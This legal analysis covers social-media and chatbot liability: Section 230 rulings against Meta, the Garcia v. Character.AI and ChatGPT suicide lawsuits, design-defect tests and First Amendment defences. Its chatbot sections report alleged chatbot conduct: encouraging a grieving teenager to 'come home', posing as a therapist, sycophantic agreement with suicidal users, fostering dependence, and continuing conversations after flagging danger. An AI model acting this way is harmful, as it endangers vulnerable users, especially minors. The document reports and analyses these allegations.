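Gonzalez Rogers asks what the company would have to change, while the Massachusetts court asks what caused the harm. If a teenager sues Meta over sleep she lost to its endless feed, her design claim fails before Gonzalez Rogers because giving the feed an end would change what Meta publishes. The claim can go ahead in Massachusetts because she might have lost the same sleep over any posts that kept her scrolling. If she instead blamed her injury on videos promoting suicide, Section 230 would probably block the claim under either approach.

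The Massachusetts decision binds only that state's courts. The law firm Crowell pointed out in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) that many courts elsewhere do not share the Massachusetts court's position. In *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026), EPIC, which had filed a brief against Meta's position, welcomed the result but regretted that the court had not adopted the Ninth Circuit's "more discerning test".

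The ruling also came on a motion to dismiss, so the state's allegations remain unproved. Law360's *Meta Tries Again To End Mass. Instagram Addiction Case* reports that in June Meta again asked the trial judge to dismiss the case, arguing that any harm came from other people's content. The judge has since scheduled a trial without a jury for May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*. At trial, Massachusetts will have to prove that the features themselves caused the harm.

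### Can anyone separate design from content?

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long followed Section 230, thinks the Massachusetts court drew a false distinction. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), he compares Instagram to a printed newspaper. An editor decides whether to run a story, whether to put it on the front page and how large to make the headline, and Goldman regards all of this as one decision to publish. He also asks what users could be addicted to other than the posts. He expects that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by saying they object only to the presentation, all of them will do so, and the statute will protect very little. Techdirt's legal objection to the Los Angeles verdict rests on the same argument.

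The Massachusetts court answered that a feature may need some content to work even though that content is not the source of the harm. In June a trial judge in the same case also challenged Meta's own version of the newspaper analogy, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*. Gonzalez Rogers, by contrast, largely agrees with Goldman about feeds and recommendation algorithms, but disagrees where a feature, such as a filter, could harm a child who never sees anyone else's post.

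Goldman's analogy works well for a recommendation algorithm, which chooses some posts over others much as an editor does. It is less convincing for an artificial delay before a feed refreshes, which conveys no judgment about any post. His question about addiction is harder to dismiss, because nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank pages. The Massachusetts court has not yet heard evidence on the factual question of whether Instagram's features harm teenagers regardless of what they are looking at.

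### The Ninth Circuit and the timing of appeals

Meta tried to get the Ninth Circuit to review Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. One exception covers immunity from suit, a right not to face a trial at all, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. The exception does not cover an ordinary defence to liability, because an appeal court can still reverse the judgment after the trial.

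In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (August 10, 2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, and dismissed the appeal. Meta had relied on another part of the statute, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law and separately rules out liability under such law. It argued that the quoted phrase must bar lawsuits, because otherwise it would add nothing to the ban on liability. The judges thought Congress had probably repeated itself to be safe. They noted that when Congress wants to grant immunity from suit, it does so explicitly, as it has in other statutes.

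The Massachusetts court had read the same phrase the opposite way four months earlier. It held that Section 230 gives immunity from suit, so it heard Meta's appeal before trial, but it ruled against Meta on the substance. Meta got no decision on the substance in California.

A company that loses a motion to dismiss in the Ninth Circuit will usually have to hand over its internal documents and go through a trial before it can appeal the judge's reading of Section 230. Many will settle first. The states' trial against Meta opened eight days after the ruling and ended in a settlement eight days after that, so it is unlikely to produce an appellate decision on which features Section 230 protects.

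Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, considers this delay the worst part. He argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the statute's real benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about small websites than about Meta. A community message board may be unable to afford years of litigation, even if it would eventually win, and might delete lawful posts to avoid the risk. EFF also criticises the judges for ignoring the *Roommates* decision, in which a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles".

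These objections have merit, but the ruling did less than Masnick's title suggests. Companies have lost an automatic right to appeal before trial when a judge rejects a Section 230 defence. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start. A company can also ask that judge for permission to appeal early, although Gonzalez Rogers refused when Meta asked after her first order.

Meta's appeal against the Los Angeles verdict may produce an answer on the substance sooner. Meta told the trial judge that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. But a decision by a California appeal court would not bind the federal judge in Oakland.

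Only the US Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question for the whole country. The Supreme Court could have done so in 2023, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but decided that case on other grounds. In June 2026 Meta asked the Court for more time to seek review of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision. In August Meta asked the Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims, as MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported.

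## Is a chatbot a product, and what would make it defective?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The case settled before any appeals court reviewed that ruling. OpenAI, which faces a larger group of lawsuits in California, calls ChatGPT a service. A plaintiff who establishes that a chatbot is a product must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

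### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI (legally Character Technologies), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide eight months earlier, at age 14. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). She assumed the allegations were true because she was deciding a motion to dismiss.

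Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character he used claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he had fallen in love with.

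His parents took him to a real therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to the character that he could "come home" to her right away. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

Garcia claimed that the app was defective and that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers. She also accused them of deceptive business practices, unjustly keeping her son's subscription fees and personal data, and intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

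### The ruling that the app was a product

Florida takes its strict liability rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement's examples of products are tangible things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to extend the rule to words and ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), for instance, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in video games and films were not products, so the makers were not strictly liable when those ideas allegedly led a customer to kill.

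Conway found a closer comparison in a Florida case against the taxi app Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any information it conveyed.

Garcia objected to the app's content, including the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and to its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and imitated human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", and allowed the product claims to the extent that they arose from those defects.

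Eric Goldman rejects this distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that intangible services should never count as products. He makes a similar objection to the social media rulings. His objection is weak for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation. It is much stronger for human mannerisms. Dots that imitate typing are part of the app, but a character's "uhm" or declaration of love is part of what the chatbot writes. Conway did not explain how a jury should separate the two. She also declined to decide, at that stage, whether the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

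### Google, the dismissed claim and the settlement

Google did not operate the app, but Conway let the claims against it continue on two theories. One was that Google had supplied a component part. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had first built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services.

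The other theory was *aiding and abetting*, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The lawsuit alleged that in 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a system's words. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. A Google spokesman said the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

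Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable when another company builds a harmful chatbot on its model, but the ruling is narrower than that. Conway relied on services that Google had adapted to Character.AI's needs, and wrote that Google would not have counted as a supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Still, a developer that rents out a dangerously sycophantic model might be supplying a defective component, even if it never sees the finished app. Small providers that do not control their model's post-training would have good reason to argue this.

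Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, that claim usually requires offensive physical contact, but every conversation took place on a screen. The alleged conduct was also aimed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. Conway did not decide whether a Florida court had personal jurisdiction over the two founders.

In July 2025 Conway refused permission for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York,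 Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. Conway's ruling therefore binds no other judge, although lawyers on both sides still cite it.

### The California cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In November, lawyers who had represented Garcia filed seven more suits and asked the California courts to put all eight before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases in the San Francisco Superior Court under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also called JCCP 5431. His order paused all challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over.

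By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation was still at an early stage in August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft.

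Most of the people in the first eight cases were adults. Five had died, including Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and three surviving adults said that ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI sold it without reasonable safety testing and that several features made users psychologically dependent:

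- a lasting memory of intimate details
- human mannerisms that suggested empathy
- excessive agreement with users' emotions
- replies that kept conversations going
- constant availability, which could replace human relationships

These allegations differ in strength. Being available at 3 a.m. does not obviously make a product defective, and many people would consider that a benefit. Agreeing with a suicidal user's reasoning has no comparable benefit. The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that the features were dangerous in combination, since a chatbot that remembers a teenager's despair and agrees with it every night poses a different risk from one that is simply available at any hour.

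OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. Earlier decisions support both sides. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge held that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The federal judge in the Oakland social media cases asked whether each challenged function resembled a tangible product and refused to classify whole platforms.

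If OpenAI won this point, the plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims but could continue with negligence claims, as K.G.M. did against Meta and YouTube. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### How courts decide that a design is defective

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader.

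Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A parent could testify that nobody expects a homework assistant to discuss suicide with a child for months. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the court limited this test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that a language model is too technical for jurors to judge that way. Oddly, the test also makes a defect harder to prove as more people learn that chatbots behave badly, because ordinary consumers then expect less safety.

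Under the *risk-utility test*, which California courts usually call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how severe and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. Once a California plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps families considerably because the company holds most of the evidence.

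States disagree about whether the plaintiff must also prove a *reasonable alternative design*, a feasible safer version that would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) generally requires one. The Florida Supreme Court declined to adopt that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

| Test | When the design is defective | Must the plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design? |
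|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | No |
| Risk-benefit in California | The dangers outweigh the benefits | No, but the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible |
| *Restatement (Third)* | A reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Yes |

A family would want to show a jury a safer version of the chatbot even where the law does not require one. The two sides would then dispute whether that version is still the same product. A companion that stops a role-play when a user mentions suicide is clearly an alternative design, but one that never expresses affection may be a different product, and the company could say that its customers did not want it.

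Many courts do not let a plaintiff use improvements a company made after an injury to prove that the earlier version was defective, because they fear this would discourage repairs. California allows this evidence in strict liability cases under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, so whether ChatGPT is a product may also determine how the family can use those controls as evidence.

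### A worked example

Suppose a family argues that a provider should have added a crisis-detection step, in which a small model would read each teenager's conversations. If it detected a suicidal crisis, the app would stop any role-play and offer a direct connection to a counsellor. Every number in this table is invented.

| Invented quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Teenage users in a year | 1,000,000 |
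| Teenagers who reveal a suicidal crisis in a chat | 1,000 |
| Deaths and serious injuries among those 1,000 without the step | 20 |
| Share of real crises that the step detects | 90% |
| Share of all other teenagers whom it wrongly flags | 1% |
| Reduction in serious harm after a correct detection | 10% |
| Running cost per teenager | $2 |
| Cost of each false alarm | $20 |
| Loss from each death or serious injury | $10 million |

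The step detects 900 of the 1,000 crises. If the harm is spread evenly, those 900 teenagers account for 18 of the 20 deaths and injuries, and a 10% reduction prevents 1.8 of them. The benefit is 1.8 × $10 million, or $18 million a year.

The step costs $2 million to run. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 teenagers, or 9,990 people, which adds about $200,000. The total of $2.2 million is about an eighth of the benefit, so a jury could reasonably find the design defective without this step.

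The provider would probably dispute how much it helps to stop the role-play and offer a counsellor after a detection, since even a perfect detector has no benefit if teenagers ignore what the app then shows them. If these steps reduced serious harm by only 1%, the benefit would fall to $1.8 million, less than the cost. The break-even reduction is about 1.2%.

The provider could also point out that about 92% of the teenagers flagged were not in crisis. At $20 each, these false alarms hardly affect the result, and each would have to cost about $1,600 to reverse it. They might cost that much if teenagers learned from them not to confide in anyone, but the provider would need evidence of this.

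The calculation also holds only if software can recognise a crisis. In his last messages, as Conway quoted them, Sewell wrote of coming home and did not mention death. A filter for words such as "suicide" would have missed them, so a detector would have needed to use the earlier conversations as well.

### What counts as the design of a learned system?

Product liability law distinguishes a design defect, which is present in every unit, from a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from the maker's own plan. Chatbots complicate this distinction because all users of a given version share the same weights, but the software generates text partly at random and each reply depends on the conversation so far. Two teenagers can send the same message and only one of them get a dangerous reply.

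In ordinary software, a plaintiff's expert can often find the faulty instruction and show how to rewrite it. National Law Review suggests that the usual defect analysis may not work for a chatbot, because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

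That difference matters less than it seems. A drug company can be responsible for a side effect without understanding the chemistry behind it, if it knew or should have known how often the effect occurs. A chatbot company also makes choices that affect every user, such as the examples and rewards used in post-training, the persona, the memory, the filters and the tests a model must pass before release. These choices can sensibly be called the chatbot's "design", and the defect would then be an unreasonably high rate of dangerous replies in a foreseeable situation.

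Experts could measure such a rate by taking a saved conversation, generating the next reply 1,000 times with the original model, and repeating this with a safer version. If dangerous replies fell from 80 to 10, to use invented numbers again, the family would have good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The company would reply that the safer version might refuse harmless requests or give worse answers elsewhere, so the experts would have to test for both problems too.

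Long conversations are harder to reconstruct. A different reply in the first week might have changed everything the teenager wrote afterwards, so an expert who replays only the last message misses most of the effect. The test also requires the exact version the teenager used, with its system prompt and stored memories, but companies often replace their models.

Users make some design choices, such as writing a character's name and description on Character.AI, so a company might blame a harmful conversation on the person who wrote the character. Garcia alleged that such characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Experts could help settle the matter by giving the user's description to a safer model and seeing whether the danger remained.

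### Failure to warn

A warning does not usually excuse a design the company could reasonably have made safer, so families plead both defective design and failure to warn.

In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son Sewell's technology, used parental controls or read software warnings. Judge Conway did not require her to show this in a complaint. It was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought more help if she had known the dangers. But the claim could have failed at trial if evidence showed that she would not have read a warning or already knew about the risk.

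Goldman questioned whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since her son used the app and she did not. This is a fair practical question, but manufacturers regularly address warnings on children's products to parents. The allegations about Sewell's therapist also suggest that if his parents had been warned that the app could cause dependence, they might have told the therapist about the app, and the therapist might have treated a different problem.

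A warning has to address the specific danger, and a notice that a character is not a real person, for example, does not warn a parent about the risk of suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal case against OpenAI over a murder and suicide, although a related case was already under way in the California state courts. One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

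OpenAI uses that difference in a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument would be harder to sustain if a teenager had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he wanted to die.

### Causation when a user dies by suicide

A family has to prove that their child would probably have survived without the defect. In the worked example, the crisis-detection step prevents 1.8 of 20 deaths and injuries, or 9%. A jury could find the design defective because the step was well worth its cost. It could still reject a particular family's claim, because on these figures the step would probably not have saved their child.

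A family has a stronger case with evidence about its own child, such as a conversation in which the teenager hesitated and the chatbot's next reply discouraged him from telling a parent. It can then argue that the chatbot made matters worse, not merely that the company failed to rescue someone. This makes the transcripts crucial, and companies may resist disclosing them. In her *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia said that her lawyers had reviewed her son's final messages but she had not been allowed to see them, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

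California courts generally treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The main exception comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), which allows a negligent defendant to be held liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. Liability is easier to establish if the defendant intended to cause serious distress, but few families could prove that a chatbot company intended this.

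Some of the families suing OpenAI argue that it was negligent because it broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, it makes little sense to call the death independent of the chatbot. But the crime requires a deliberate act, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's output can show what the company intended.

In *Garcia*, Conway addressed suicide mainly as a question of duty. A Florida defendant normally has no duty to prevent suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital does, and she found no authority for treating control over an app as custody. She relied instead on the general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take reasonable care to reduce it. That was enough for the negligence claim to continue, but Garcia would still have had to prove causation at trial.

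In November 2025 OpenAI told the court in *Raine* that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

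Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is a serious obstacle for the family because it suggests that he might have died anyway. It is not a complete defence, since a defendant that makes an existing condition worse is liable for the additional harm. The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked as intended. But they also suggest that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and let the conversation continue, which the family can argue was the defect.

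OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. The family has a good legal answer, because a company has to design for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it is foreseeable that teenagers will ignore an age rule. Minors can also cancel most contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf.

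Even so, the terms may influence a jury. California juries can divide responsibility between a company and the person who died, and reduce the damages to match. If a jury awarded $10 million and assigned 30% of the responsibility to a teenager who had deliberately evaded the safeguards, the award would fall to $7 million.

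## Does Section 230 or the First Amendment protect what a chatbot says?

Section 230 probably does not protect text a chatbot composes, although no American court appears to have ruled directly on the question by early December 2026. The First Amendment may be the stronger defence. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not ready to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at the start of the case, and the parties settled before she returned to the question.

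### Who creates a chatbot's reply?

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A company and a user can therefore both be providers of the same text, and the company has no protection for text it partly created.

If courts read "in part" literally, Section 230 would protect almost nothing, because every website does something to the posts it displays. Courts instead ask whether the company made a *material contribution* to what makes the content unlawful. That is why the court in *Roommates* protected the blank comments box but not the required questions.

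Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* discusses two decisions from 2025 in which courts denied Section 230 protection. The federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states denied it to EZ Lynk, an app store for software that modifies cars. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked closely with developers whose apps defeat emissions controls. Goldman objects to this decision, arguing that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. A federal judge in California denied protection to LiveRamp, which allegedly assembled records of people's activities into profiles for sale, because it was at least partly responsible for creating the profiles.

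If a chatbot advises a depressed 15-year-old not to confide in her parents, the result of the test depends on where the advice came from.

If the model composed the reply, no other person wrote it, and the company is probably its provider. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Wyden has taken the same view. Judges do not have to follow what legislators say about a statute decades later, but the statute's words "in whole or in part" support Cox and Wyden's view.

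The contrary argument is that a language model only rearranges other people's material, since its weights come from text that others wrote and it replies to whatever the user typed. Nolan (2025) explains in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that courts have protected "content neutral" algorithms that sort or match users' posts without altering them. A company could claim the same protection for a chatbot that processes everyone's messages in the same way. Jess Miers, a law professor, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT, but Brown reports that she now regards chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" whose developers at least partly create the output.

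Miers's later position is more convincing. A neutral tool passes on a message whose author the injured person can sue, but a sentence that a model composes usually has no other author. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that if the chatbot itself counted as the other provider, a person it defamed would have no recourse against anyone. The LiveRamp decision also suggests that a company can create something new out of other people's information.

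If the chatbot quotes a web page word for word, the company resembles a search engine that displays an extract, and Section 230 probably applies. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Nolan that Section 230 often still protects this "extractive" use of AI. It is much less likely to cover a summary that adds something the page did not contain. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, a Munich court applying German law recently treated such summaries as Google's own content. Google's AI overviews had tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies.

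If the advice came from a character that another user wrote, it matters which words caused the harm. Section 230 would probably cover an opening greeting that the user typed in full. It would be much harder to apply to later replies, which the company's model composes from the user's description. If that description told the character to isolate people from their families, both the user and the model that followed the instruction contributed to the harm. The company would have to show that its model acted only as a neutral tool.

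Finally, the girl might have *steered the chatbot into giving the reply*. If she asked it to repeat a sentence and it did, she supplied the words and the company has a good defence. If she spent an hour evading the safeguards, the position is less clear. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", and Miers thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately defeated them, according to Brown. Miers's point is sensible, but it seems to bear on negligence rather than Section 230, whose protection does not depend on whether a company was careful. Telling a companion chatbot about one's despair is ordinary use and does not count as steering.

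xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has tried in court to put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it took a man from South Carolina to court, alleging that he had made sexual abuse images of children with Grok, while defending itself against plaintiffs who blame the company for such images (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

### What courts have decided about generative AI

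The most relevant rulings on Section 230 come from the federal trial court in the Northern District of California, and none of them concerns a conversation with a chatbot. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares three of these rulings.

| Case | What it was about | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | X's use of AI to moderate its users' content | X kept its protection |
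| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Scam advertisements on Facebook that used an Australian businessman's image | Meta's advertising tools might have contributed enough to remove the protection |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Unlawful advertisements that Meta's generative AI tools allegedly helped to create | Same as in *Forrest* |

These results are consistent because a post remains somebody else's when a company uses AI to decide whether it stays up, but a company whose AI rewrites an advertisement may be one of its authors. A companion chatbot does far more of the writing than Meta's advertising tools did. However, *Forrest* and *Bouck* left the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss and binds no other court, and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

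Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's side, told Nolan that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence is probably not valid for chatbots. The choice may also have been tactical, because a company that wants a judge to see its characters' words as expression on its own service would not want to argue in the same motion that other people provided them. Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character.AI, has since written that courts are becoming reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

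Judges have decided other chatbot cases on different grounds. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel attributes the result to ordinary defamation principles. In its account, the judge thought that ChatGPT's disclaimers would stop a reasonable person from taking the output as fact, and that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. The judge said the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

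A lawsuit in California by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material, could lead to a direct ruling. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, describes it as a possible test of Section 230. Congress could also settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the statute, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Brown opposes such a blanket exclusion because some cases are less clear, for example when a user manipulates the chatbot.

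### What *Garcia* decided about speech

The First Amendment restrains the government, but companies can also raise it against private plaintiffs. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that a state uses its own power when its courts award damages for speech.

Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's claims on First Amendment grounds. According to Courthouse News, Blavin wrote that "the medium makes no difference" and relied on earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company compared its characters with the computer-controlled characters in video games. It argued in its motion that Garcia's demands would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users" to take part in and receive protected speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

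Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights, much as a bookseller can defend its customers' right to read. But users have a right to receive the chatbot's output only if it is speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. She thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by" a language model qualify. According to Legal Newsline, she also suggested that the technology might differ from books, films and video games.

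Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling in its title. Judge Conway found the company's explanation inadequate at an early stage. A better explanation could succeed before another judge, or could have succeeded before her later. The free speech group FIRE, which urged the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to allow an immediate appeal, called her analysis cursory.

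### Speech without a speaker

A language model has no constitutional rights, so a First Amendment defence has to rest on the rights of its developers or users.

The argument from *listeners' rights* has a good precedent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not the foreign senders. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that minors also have protected rights to receive speech online. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

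In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one supporter of protecting chatbot output warns that without such protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. This is a strong reason to give output some protection, but it does not mean that every reply is protected equally, just as not all human speech is protected equally.

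TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief on the other side in *Garcia*. It argued that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human created. It also argued that a judge needs a factual record before deciding the question. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) treats AI as a tool for communication and argues that the First Amendment protects expression however people produce it.

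Both sides have a point, because some replies reflect human choices much more than others. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the judgment to AI. If a provider trains its model to discourage self-harm, the model's replies plausibly express the provider's values. But it is hard to identify whose expression the First Amendment would protect if the model urges a teenager to die and nobody at the company wanted that. The company could say that it meant its characters to talk that way, but saying so could hurt its case with a jury. Character.AI probably relied on listeners' rights because that argument avoids this problem.

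### When words cause an injury

If a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment would defeat most injury claims unless plaintiffs can meet the test for incitement, according to Clay Calvert of the think tank AEI. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Almost no chatbot case would meet that standard, because the company rarely intends the harm and suicide is generally not a crime.

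Calvert's view has support in California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a state appeal court applied the incitement test to Osbourne's "Suicide Solution" and rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to his records. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court had upheld an award against a radio station whose live contest led two teenagers to race each other and force another driver off the road, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. The *McCollum* court distinguished that case partly because the station had urged listeners to act in real time, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier. A chatbot responds immediately to what one person has just written, which seems closer to the radio contest than to a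 record.

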